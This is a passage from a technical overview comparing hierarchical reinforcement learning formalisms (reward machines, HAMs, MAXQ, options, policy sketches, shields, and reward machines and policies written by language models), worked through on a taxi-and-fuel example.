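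4. The agent finds some wood, and the machine again signals success too early. No three-state machine fits all the traces now, because the toolshed must lead to success after wood but not before it. The solver adds a fourth state, which in effect means "has wood".
5. The agent steps into lava and the episode ends. The machine did not signal failure, so the solver adds a transition to the failure state.

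Between these repairs, the agent uses its current machine to learn policies, even if the machine is wrong.

The solver selects a machine by its agreement with the stored traces, and adds a state only when no smaller machine fits. It does not measure whether the machine speeds up learning.

LHRM learns easy tasks first, so that the machines for harder tasks can call the earlier ones. In the crafting game, LHRM learned a hierarchy for filling a bucket with milk in 1.5 seconds. Learning a single machine for the same task took LHRM 3.2 seconds and took three rival methods between 17 and 348 seconds. For making a book, LHRM learned a hierarchy within a few minutes, but learning a useful single machine was not feasible within the two-hour limit.

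Two of the rival methods instead judge a machine by how well it predicts the next event, which works badly in a game where almost any event can happen at any time. DeepSynth, one of the two, produced machines with about 13 states and 93 transitions for the milk task, although 4 states and 3 transitions are enough.

LHRM can't learn until the agent has completed a task by some other means, so it can't shorten the search for the first reward. On later tasks, the agent can explore with skills it has already learned. In the four-room grid with lava, an agent that explored with ordinary actions needed 128 times as many episodes to collect successful traces for the milk task as one that used learned skills. The skills helped much less on open grids without lava, where random exploration eventually finds most things.

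A growing library of machines slows the solver down by giving it more possible calls to consider. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues specified which machines each task needed, the solver ran five to seven times faster in the crafting game, so the designer's knowledge is still useful. The designer also has to supply the tasks, their difficulty levels and a labelling function.

The learned machine can be wrong about anything the traces don't cover. If the agent has never stepped into lava, the smallest machine that fits its experience has no rule about lava. A designer can't use this method to enforce a safety rule from the first step, because the agent has to break the rule before it can learn it.

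### Learning machines that control behaviour

A HAM is harder to learn than a reward machine because it restricts what the agent does. The agent can check a reward machine against old traces, but it has to act under a HAM to find out how good the HAM is. This may be why Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found many studies on learning reward machines and few on learning HAMs.

*Automatic formation of the structure of abstract machines in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Panov and Skrynnik, 2018) treats the design of a HAM as a second reinforcement learning problem. In this "internal" problem, the state is the graph of the machine built so far, and an action changes the graph, for example by adding an edge. After a change, the algorithm checks that the machine can reach its stop state and has no forbidden loops. If the machine fails, the change gets a very large penalty. If it passes, the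 agent runs it in the real task for several episodes, and the total reward from those episodes becomes the reward for the change. The algorithm uses Q-learning to learn which changes tend to lead to good machines.

The signal here is the reward the agent earns under the structure, which is closer to what a designer cares about than agreement with traces. It is also noisy and slow to measure. A graph with five machine states has 20 possible edges, which gives about a million possible sets of edges. The rules for valid machines exclude most of these sets, but the agent still needs several episodes for each one it tries.

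Panov and Skrynnik tested the idea on a simulated arm with a magnet that stacks metal cubes. They trained it on towers of three and four cubes and tested it on a tower of five, where the learned machines helped the agent converge much faster than plain Q-learning. The experiments were preliminary and used a simplified procedure to combine the machines, and they acknowledge that they had not fully demonstrated the approach.

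### Discovering options and task hierarchies

Option-critic, a 2017 method by Bacon, Harb and Precup, learns options from the task reward while the agent learns the task. The designer chooses how many options there are, and the agent adjusts their internal policies and stopping conditions. An equation for options in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, the 2025 overview, helps to show how reward can shape a stopping condition. When option $o$ brings the agent to state $s'$, the value of being there is

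$$u(o,s') = (1-\beta)\,q(s',o) + \beta\,v(s')$$

where $\beta$ is the probability of stopping, $q$ the value of continuing with $o$, and $v$ the value of choosing again. If continuing is worth 8 and choosing again is worth 10, a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives 9 and a $\beta$ of 0.6 gives 9.2, so a learner that follows the reward will make the option stop more often in that state.

The same equation shows why reward alone is a weak guide to structure. If the agent always makes the best choice when an option ends, $v$ can never be lower than $q$, because continuing with $o$ is one of its choices. Stopping then never looks worse than continuing, so the options may shrink until each lasts a single step. The agent loses nothing in the long run, since ordinary actions are enough for an optimal policy, but it no longer has multi-step actions to speed up its learning.

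Discovery methods add requirements that shape the options an agent learns. They may reward each option for reaching its own subgoal, or favour options that behave differently from one another. A designer can also fix the probability that an option stops at each step. With a probability of 0.1, an option lasts ten steps on average. These requirements are a weaker form of prior knowledge than a hierarchical abstract machine (HAM), but someone still has to choose them. In the crafting game of Andreas and colleagues, the agent given policy sketches did far better than option-critic, which discovers its own options.

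Several algorithms, such as HI-MAT and HierGen, build MAXQ-style task hierarchies from recorded demonstrations. *Planning with Abstract Learned Models While Learning Transferable Subtasks* (Winder, Milani et al., 2019) starts with a hierarchy that HierGen has extracted from recordings labelled as successes or failures. It then turns each subtask into its own small MDP, with separate conditions for success and failure, so that the agent can plan inside one subtask without working through all the subtasks below it.

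This makes it easier to change the hierarchy later. In their example, a taxi that has learned the usual task moves to a city where it also needs fuel. The designer adds a Refuel subtask under the root, and the agent keeps what it has learned about the other subtasks. That works only if the old subtasks can still ignore fuel, which Navigate couldn't do in Dietterich's fuel example.

### Does discovery pay for itself?

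The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* states that it isn't yet clear what makes a structure good, or in which problems finding one helps. It also notes that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task without one.

Reusing the discovered structure across tasks can make up for the episodes needed to discover it. Suppose discovery takes 50,000 episodes and then cuts training for each new task from 10,000 episodes to 4,000. Discovery reduces the total number of episodes only if the agent learns at least nine related tasks. An agent with only one task could learn it without discovery in 10,000 episodes.

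Starting from existing knowledge can also reduce the effort of finding the structure. The overview lists stored data and large pretrained models, such as language models, as sources besides the agent's own experience. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of how people make things, so it may be able to predict without trial and error that a stone pickaxe comes before iron.

### Reward machines written by a language model

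Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had the language model GPT-4o write reward machines from a description of the task in ordinary English and a picture of the environment. The model wrote three things:

- the reward machine itself, with its states, transitions and rewards
- Python code for the labelling function, which detects events such as "the agent picked up the blue key"
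- a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key"

A second language model then criticised the draft and the first one revised it, for several rounds. A person could take the critic's place in any round. The paper lists where that was necessary:

| Task | Problem with the draft | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | No transition for dropping the key | Pointed out the gap, which GPT-4o then filled |
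| Find a key in a corridor of rooms | Too few intermediate rewards | Suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms |
| Robot manipulation | The robot learned to grasp the object without moving it to its target | Changed the sizes of the rewards |
| Two other door-and-key tasks; mining a diamond | None that needed a person | Nothing |

The robot problem showed up in a trained agent's behaviour, so finding it took training time as well as attention. GPT-4o did well on the diamond task, set in a Minecraft-like world, and Creus Castanver and colleagues attribute this to its prior knowledge of such games.

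The machines greatly improved learning. On three long door-and-key tasks, the agent with a machine reached almost the maximum reward, while a plain learner, a learner with an exploration bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself made no progress. In the diamond task, the agent with a machine learned the whole sequence of wood, stone, iron and diamond, while the plain learner made almost no progress. The results come from only three random seeds, but the gaps are wide.

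None of those three baselines had a reward machine, and the plain learner received a reward only at the end of the task. The comparison therefore shows that a machine with intermediate rewards is useful, which was already known from hand-written machines. To test whether GPT-4o writes machines as well as a designer does, we would need to train agents on the same tasks with a designer's machines.

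The written instructions solve a problem that policy sketches have with synonyms. The agent's network receives each instruction encoded as numbers, with similar phrases getting similar numbers. An agent trained on two tasks solved a third, which combined familiar steps in a new way, without more training. When Creus Castanver and colleagues trained one agent on ten tasks at once, it needed both the encoded instructions and the machine's rewards to do well.

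They also claim that the extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if no loop through the machine's states has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds everything the agent can collect without finishing. The first condition stops the agent from picking up and dropping a key forever. In their machine, picking up the key adds 0.1 to the reward and dropping it subtracts 0.1.

The conditions aren't quite enough when success is uncertain. Suppose the final reward is 1. One route gives 0.2 for subgoals and reaches the goal 90% of the time, while another gives no subgoal reward but always reaches the goal. The first is worth $0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1$ and the second is worth 1, so the agent learns to take the less reliable route. With the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, the agent would lose the 0.2 at the end of the episode, and the second route would still be worth more.

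In a larger test, several open models wrote machines for 1,000 small grid tasks. Larger models got them right more often, and some did better on the machine than on the labelling code. A language model from the Qwen3 family scored the results, and nobody checked them by hand. Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest models tested, belongs to the same family, so the judge may overlook the same mistakes.

### Policies written by a language model

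A language model can also write the policy itself. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* presents LLM-GS, which uses GPT-4 to write programs that control Karel, the simulated grid robot, and then improves them by hill climbing. Because GPT-4 was trained on far more Python than Karel code, it writes each program in a restricted form of Python, which software converts to Karel's language.

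| Task | Valid programs, written directly | Valid programs, via Python | Best score before the search, via Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 45% | 89% | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 76% | 95% | 0.63 |
| Seeder | 88% | 75% | 0.90 |
| CleanHouse | 76% | 85% | 0.29 |
| Snake | 30% | 99% | 0.09 |

Using Python as an intermediate step raised the share of valid programs on nine of the ten tasks, all except Seeder. Valid programs can still perform poorly, though. On Snake, 99% of the programs ran, but the best one scored 0.09 out of 1.

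The hill climbing deals with this second kind of error by running each program and measuring its reward. Because GPT-4's programs are often close to a good one, the search begins cautiously, with 32 variants per step, and widens to 2,048 if it hasn't succeeded. The number of variants $k$ follows

$$\log_2 k = (1-r)\log_2 32 + r \log_2 2048$$

where $r$ rises from 0 to 1 as the search uses up its budget. At $r = 0.5$, the right-hand side is $2.5 + 5.5 = 8$, so the search tries 256 variants.

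On the two-room DoorKey task, LLM-GS found a full solution after about 500,000 program evaluations. Earlier search methods, including hill climbing from random programs, had not converged after a million. GPT-4's drafts already divided the task into two stages, and the search mainly had to repair the robot's navigation. Each evaluation runs the program on 32 versions of the task, so LLM-GS still needed a lot of experience, about 16 million episodes in total.

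The experimenters also tried letting GPT-4 revise its own programs, with feedback that ranged from the scores alone to a record of when each line ran. The programs stopped improving after about two rounds. The experimenters used a version of GPT-4 from April 2024, so the result may not hold for newer models.

LLM-GS, like ARM-FM, was compared with other automatic methods and not with a programmer. Adapting it to two additional Karel tasks took little work. The experimenters changed only the English description of the task, and LLM-GS still found better programs with fewer evaluations than hill climbing that started from random programs. They reused the description of Karel's world, its commands and the rules of its language, which someone had already written.

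### Language models inside a fixed program

Many applications now call a language model several times from an ordinary program. A program that researches a question might look like this:

```
repeat 3 times:
    query = WriteQuery(question, passages so far)
    add the results of Search(query) to the passages
answer = WriteAnswer(question, passages)
```

WriteQuery and WriteAnswer are calls to a language model, each with its own instructions, and everything else is fixed code. This closely resembles a partial program. The loop and the search are the parts the designer knew how to write, and the model calls are choice points.

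The two kinds of program differ in the choices they allow. At a choice point in the taxi program, the agent picks one of four directions, all of which the designer can examine in advance, whereas a model call can return any text. The program may check the format and stop if it can't find a query in the output, but it can't list the possible queries or rule out the bad ones.

The model also gets less information than a HAM learner does. Parr and Russell's theorem assumes that the agent makes decisions based on the whole joint state, whereas WriteQuery receives only the inputs that the program passes to it. This works like state abstraction and keeps the inputs short. Dietterich gave conditions under which a subtask can safely ignore part of the state, but nobody has checked conditions like these for a typical language-model program.

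Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, use reinforcement learning to train the model inside such a program. They adapt GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. In a program, only the first call is guaranteed to receive the same prompt every time, since later prompts contain earlier outputs. The main version of their method, multi-module GRPO, therefore runs the whole program several times on one question and groups the calls by their place in the program, so that all the first calls to WriteQuery form one group and all the second calls form another.

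Each call receives the final reward $r_i$ of the run it belongs to, and the method compares it with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four runs earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every call in a successful run gets about 0.58 and every call in the failed run gets about −1.73. Training makes the outputs from the successful runs more likely and those from the failed run less likely.

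This assigns credit coarsely. If the failed run had excellent queries and a poor final answer, training discourages the queries too. HAMQ-learning avoids this by estimating a value for each choice point, but its table can't hold an entry for every possible text. Multi-module GRPO relies on averaging over many runs instead.

Ziems and colleagues tested the training method on sorting banking questions into categories, checking claims against several documents, and delegating requests without revealing private details. They used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each. Training improved accuracy by 7% on average over the untrained models. Results were best when they optimised the prompts automatically and then trained the model. This was 11% better than the untrained model, 5% better than optimised prompts alone and 3% better than training alone. The program stayed the same throughout,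 so the experiment doesn't show whether a different program would have worked better.

Multi-module GRPO learns by changing the model's weights. EnCompass (2025), a framework for writing agent programs, only searches, trying several outputs at the open calls without changing the weights. The fixed program can greatly reduce the number of calls this search needs. Suppose a program makes ten calls, each output is good half the time, and the run succeeds only if all ten are good. Repeating the whole program until it succeeds takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ runs on average, or 10,240 calls. If the program can detect a bad output immediately and repeat just that call, it needs about 20.

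Such a check is often the hardest part to write, because a query can look sensible and still return nothing useful. Searching also takes the same effort again for the next question, whereas a trained model keeps its improvement.

Experiments on 8-billion-parameter models don't show how companies train their leading models in 2026. Many products run those models inside fixed programs, but a user can't tell whether the model was also trained inside one.

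### When the author of the constraint is unreliable

The theorems about partial programs and reward machines don't depend on who wrote the structure. HAMQ-learning converges to the best policy that a HAM permits, even if a language model wrote the HAM carelessly. But if the agent or a language model produced the structure, the best permitted policy may be poor, or the reward machine may describe the wrong task.

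Small error rates add up across a reward machine's transitions. If a machine needs ten transitions and a language model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole machine is right with probability $0.98^{10} \approx 82\%$, so about 180 of 1,000 such machines would contain a mistake. As with hand-written machines, the training curve may not reveal the mistake.

Software can catch some of these errors by checking that the success state is reachable, that no event leads to two states at once, and that no loop earns a positive reward. Creus Castanver and colleagues suggest formal verification as a way to rely less on human reviewers. But a machine that lacks the transition for a dropped key would pass all three checks, because it is still well formed. Only a reviewer who knows that the agent can drop keys could notice the gap.

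A second language model may have that information too, but its usefulness as a critic depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Suppose the first model omits some hazard in 10% of its drafts and the critic misses 20% of those omissions. If these failures are independent, 2% of the final machines have the fault, but the rate stays at 10% if both models miss the same hazard for the same reason.

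How much an error in the structure matters depends on what the structure is for. The Karel programs from GPT-4 were only starting points for a search, and the task's own reward exposed the bad ones. A poor potential for reward shaping is also harmless in the long run. A reward machine or a shield may have no such independent test, because the structure itself defines success or harm. A designer with limited time can let a language model write starting programs and shaping potentials unsupervised, and spend her time on the reward and the safety rules.

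In a program that calls a language model, the fixed code still gives guarantees about everything except the text the model writes. The research program above makes at most three searches, whatever the model writes, and it can't send email if its code contains no function for doing so. These guarantees still hold if the model is trained further, but a language model that can edit the code could remove them.

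## How do the formalisms compare on one task?

Each formalism requires the designer to have a different kind of knowledge. The taxi task is small enough to write out in all seven, which makes it easier to see what she must know for each and what she leaves to the agent.

### Seven specifications

A partial program gives the order of the work and leaves the driving open:

```
until the taxi is on the passenger's square:
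    choose North, South, East or West
Pickup
until the taxi is on the destination square:
    choose North, South, East or West
Putdown
```

The designer has to know the order of the steps, and the agent learns the routes. Bai and Russell's version leaves slightly more to the agent, which also chooses between fetching and delivering, but it still requires driving to come before Pickup.

With options, she writes complete routines:

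```
Drive to Red:
    may start on any square except Red
    follows the written route
    stops at Red
```

The routines for Green, Blue and Yellow have the same form. Each of the four routines needs a direction for each of 24 squares, so the designer has to work out 96 directions and in effect solves the maze herself. If these options replace the driving actions, the agent only learns which named square to drive to and when to use Pickup and Putdown.

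The taxi's MAXQ graph, in short form, is:

```
Root, until the passenger is delivered: Get, Put
Get, until the passenger is aboard: Navigate(passenger's square), Pickup
Put, until the passenger is out: Navigate(destination), Putdown
Navigate(t), until the taxi is on t: North, South, East, West
```

The designer has to know when each subtask is complete. She also has to know which features each subtask can ignore, because without state abstraction MAXQ learned more slowly than plain Q-learning. The agent learns the routes and discovers that driving comes before Pickup.

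A single policy sketch, "fetch, deliver", would tell the agent very little, because neither name appears in another task. The designer can create repetition by treating each pair of pickup and destination squares as a separate task, with 16 sketches such as these:

```
Red to Blue:  go to Red, pick up, go to Blue, put down
Red to Green: go to Red, pick up, go to Green, put down
```

"Go to Red" now appears in seven of the 16 sketches. The designer has to know the order of the steps and hide the destination from the subpolicies. Otherwise, "go to Red" could use it to identify the task and behave differently in each one. The agent learns what to do for each name, including which routes to take.

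A reward machine describes only what earns reward. With the same rewards as before, the two events that change its state are:

```
Waiting: Pickup on the passenger's square -> Aboard
Aboard: Putdown on the destination square -> Finished
```

The designer has to know what counts as a delivery and how to detect each event, and the agent has to learn all of the behaviour.

For a programmatic policy, she supplies a language:

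```
program: an action, or "if test: program, else: program"
test:    passenger aboard? on the target square?
         wall to the north? target further north? (same for other directions)
action:  North, South, East, West, Pickup, Putdown
```

Here the target is the passenger's square until he is aboard, and then the destination. The designer has to know which tests matter, and the computer has to find the program. This language could not be expressive enough for a map with dead ends, because the taxi has to drive away from its target to leave one, and a program without memory might turn back after one square.

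The basic taxi task contains nothing dangerous, so the nearest thing to a safety rule is a ban on illegal actions. A shield could enforce it with two lines:

```
block Pickup unless the taxi is on the waiting passenger's square
block Putdown unless the passenger is aboard and the taxi is at the destination
```

In this task, the shield leaves only slightly more Q-values to learn than the partial program. The shielded agent has 2,020 (four driving moves in 500 states, Pickup in 16 and Putdown in 4), compared with 1,920 for the program. The difference comes entirely from the 20 states where the program immediately picks up or puts down the passenger, while the shielded agent has to learn to do so.

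The table compares the seven specifications. It assumes that options replace the driving actions and that learners store their values in tables.

| Formalism | What the designer specifies | Policies excluded | Standard of optimality | Guaranteed during training | What fails if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial program | Order of steps, open choices | Any that departs from the program | Hierarchical | The agent follows the program | The best permitted policy may be poor |
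| Options | Complete routines | Turning or stopping between named squares | Hierarchical | Each routine runs as written | A bad route stays bad |
| MAXQ graph | Subtasks, end conditions, allowed actions | Leaving a subtask early or using an unlisted action | Recursive | Each subtask uses only its listed actions | The agent may solve every subtask and still do badly overall |
| Policy sketch | Order of named subtasks | None directly, but each name has one subpolicy | None proved | Nothing | The agent learns one skill twice, or one subpolicy has to do two jobs |
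| Reward machine | What earns reward | None | Unrestricted, with counterfactual learning | Nothing | The agent learns the wrong task |
| Programmatic policy | A language | Any the language can't express | None in general, because the search can miss the best program | Only what holds for every program in the language | There may be no good program to find |
| Shield | Forbidden events, a model of the environment | Any that could lead to a forbidden event | Best policy among permitted actions | No forbidden event, if the model is right | An unlisted harm can happen, or useful actions stay blocked |

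### A taxi that needs fuel

Dietterich describes a variation in which each move uses one unit of fuel. If the taxi runs out of fuel before the delivery, it loses 20 points and the trial ends. A new action, Fillup, fills the tank at a filling station. With ten possible fuel levels, the number of states rises from 500 to 5,000.

The reward machine needs only one new rule, which moves it to a failure state with a reward of −20 when the tank is empty. The rule doesn't have to mention the filling station, because the machine excludes no policy and the agent can discover Fillup for itself. Without the penalty, the agent can learn to run out of fuel instead of making the delivery. Suppose that, on a larger map, the taxi has three units of fuel left, and refuelling and completing the delivery would take 25 actions. The delivery then gives a total reward of $20 - 25 = -5$, while driving until the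 tank is empty gives $-3$.

The MAXQ graph and Bai and Russell's program both fail completely at first, and more training can't help, because no policy they permit includes Fillup. The designer can fix this by adding Refuel to Root's list of choices, with a short definition that runs Navigate to reach the station, then Fillup. The four-step partial program has no such list, so the designer has to insert a choice between refuelling and carrying on before each drive.

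With these repairs, the taxi can refuel only between subtasks. In Bai and Russell's version the taxi sometimes slips sideways, so a drive may use more fuel than expected. A programmable HAM can handle this with an interrupt that sends the taxi to the station when fuel is low, but the designer has to decide what counts as low.

MAXQ also loses a state abstraction at Root, even if Root receives the penalty for an empty tank so that Navigate can ignore fuel. Before fuel was added, Root could ignore the taxi's starting square because Get always ends on the passenger's square, but the starting square now affects how much fuel is left. The number of values Root needs for Get therefore grows from 16 to as many as $25 \times 10 \times 4 \times 4 = 4{,}000$.

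The options adapt more easily. The old routes are still the shortest, and the designer adds one more for driving to the station. If moves never slip, she can also keep the taxi from running out of fuel partway by adding a line to each starting condition that requires enough fuel for the whole route.

A policy sketch has no conditions, so it can't contain the instruction "refuel if the tank is low". The designer would need a second version of each of the 16 sketches and some other way to choose between the versions. For programmatic policies, the designer has to add a fuel test and the Fillup action to the language, and the computer then has to search again, perhaps starting from the old program.

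The shield's two rules are still correct but don't account for fuel. The designer can add a third, which blocks any move that would leave too little fuel to reach the station. If moves never slip and the taxi starts with enough fuel, it will never run out. If moves can slip, a shield that allows no risk must guard against the taxi slipping every time it tries to return. Only the station is then safe, so the shield never lets the taxi leave. The designer would need a probabilistic shield, which accepts a small risk.

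### What each formalism can express

Some of these failures occur because the formalism can't express something, and others only because expressing it is awkward. According to Andre and Russell, Parr showed that HAMs are at least as expressive as options. To turn an option into a machine, the designer writes a machine with no choice states whose transitions follow the option's policy. A random transition to the stop state reproduces the option's stopping probability, and the calling machine offers the new machine only where the option may start. If the option times out after 20 steps, the machine needs extra states to count them.

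Programmable HAMs can also express MAXQ graphs and teleo-reactive programs. A teleo-reactive program is a list of rules in order of priority, and the agent always acts on the first rule whose condition holds. For the taxi, it could be:

```
passenger aboard and taxi at the destination: Putdown
passenger aboard: drive to the destination
taxi on the passenger's square: Pickup
otherwise: drive to the passenger
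```

If the passenger gets out halfway, the second condition stops holding and the taxi immediately goes back for him. A programmable HAM's abort mechanism produces the same behaviour. Andre and Russell say only that plain HAMs can't easily express such programs. The richer language shortens programs but doesn't make new policies possible.

MAXQ can't express everything that a HAM can, as the step-counting machine in the maze showed. Another machine in the maze moves forward to a wall and then follows it sideways, and Dietterich had to split it into two subtasks. He also gave some subtasks a makeshift memory by passing them the agent's starting position as a parameter.

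Reward machines and Bonet and Geffner's planning sketches both describe subgoals. A reward machine can specify an order that is part of the goal, such as visiting Red, then Green, then Blue. A planning sketch describes subgoals that follow from the goal and the rules of the problem. For example, if the goal is "the passenger is at Blue", picking him up is a subgoal even though the goal doesn't include it, because the taxi can't deliver him otherwise.

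A reward machine also adds variables, so the learner works with pairs of environment and machine states, while a sketch uses only features of the environment state. Bonet and Geffner point out that sketches come with a theory of where to split a problem and a test for endless cycles. That test would be unsuitable for reward machines that are meant to loop, such as the one for the task where the half-cheetah runs laps.

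### From a MAXQ graph to a program

The taxi's MAXQ graph becomes a programmable HAM in four steps:

1. Write one machine for each subtask. Navigate takes its target square as a parameter.
2. Begin each machine with a test of the subtask's end condition. If the condition holds, go to the stop state.
3. Otherwise, go to a choice state that lists the subtask's actions, leaving out any subtask whose own end condition already holds.
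4. Carry out the chosen action or call the chosen machine, and then return to the test.

The result for Get is:

```
Get:
    until the passenger is aboard:
        choose Navigate(passenger's square) or Pickup
```

The translated program permits every policy that the graph permits, plus some in which Navigate behaves differently depending on whether Get or Put calls it. In the two-exit room, translating the graph and switching to HAMQ-learning would shorten the robot's trip from 13 steps to 7.

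The drawback is a larger table. For the basic taxi task, the translated program has these Q-values:

| Decision | Choice points | Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Which way to drive | 480 | 1,920 |
| Drive or Pickup | 384 | 768 |
| Drive or Putdown | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 876 | 2,712 |

The last decision arises at only 12 choice points because Put always starts on the square where the passenger got in. MAXQ with state abstraction needs only 632 values. The translation keeps the graph's structure but no longer lets the learner ignore features. Andre and Russell's three-part split can partly restore this ability.

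### Why benchmark scores seldom settle the question

In Bai and Russell's comparison of HAMs with MAXQ on the taxi task, the learners differed in what they were given about the order of driving and Pickup. Only the HAM, not the MAXQ graph, offered a choice between driving one square and two. The scores reflect these differences as well as the quality of the algorithms.

Part of the gap would be easy to close, because Dietterich's definition lets a subtask's actions depend on the state. Get could allow Pickup only on the passenger's square, and the MAXQ learner would then have the right order from the start too. Bai and Russell didn't test this version.

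Prior knowledge can also enter through settings that look like technical details, such as initial values. In the maze, Dietterich set some of MAXQ's initial values to about −40 because he knew that the hallway after an intersection could take about 40 steps. Plain Q-learning started with about −200 everywhere. Tuning also affects the comparison. Dietterich chose the learning rate separately for each method on the taxi task, while Bai and Russell used 0.125 for all of theirs. A shared setting may suit one method better than another, even though it looks fairer.

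Giving both learners exactly the same knowledge is sometimes impossible, as the maze translation showed. Even when it is possible, the scores may not reflect the difference that matters to the designer. For example, the plain and programmable HAMs for the mail robot would have identical learning curves, but the programmable one is much easier to write. The designer's knowledge of her task is therefore often a better guide to choosing a formalism than a published learning curve.

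### Combining formalisms

A designer can combine a reward machine with a shield, and the two work well together because the reward machine defines the goal and the shield limits the actions. The taxi learns with pairs of environment and machine states, and the shield removes unsafe actions. The taxi then looks for the policy that earns the most reward from the machine using the actions that remain.

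Suppose the shield forbids crossing a weak bridge with a passenger aboard but lets an empty taxi cross. When the empty taxi crosses, counterfactual learning also calculates what the crossing would have earned in the state Aboard. The learner must leave out this blocked move when it looks for the best action in Aboard, or it will overestimate the value of carrying a passenger to the bridge.

The hierarchical method of Toro Icarte and colleagues combines reward machines with options. The designer writes only the machine and gets the list of subtasks from it. If we include the options for staying in a machine state, one of their office machines produces nine options, and the taxi's machine would produce four. The hierarchies of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also give the reward description a structure much like a HAM's.

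A partial program and a shield can interfere with each other if the designer builds them separately. Suppose she adds the fuel shield to the original four-step program, which has no Fillup. As fuel runs low, the shield permits only moves towards the station. The taxi arrives with an empty tank, and the program gives it no way to fill up. The shield's calculation assumed that the taxi could use Fillup because the environment allows it. Running the calculation on pairs of environment and program states would have exposed the missing action before training.
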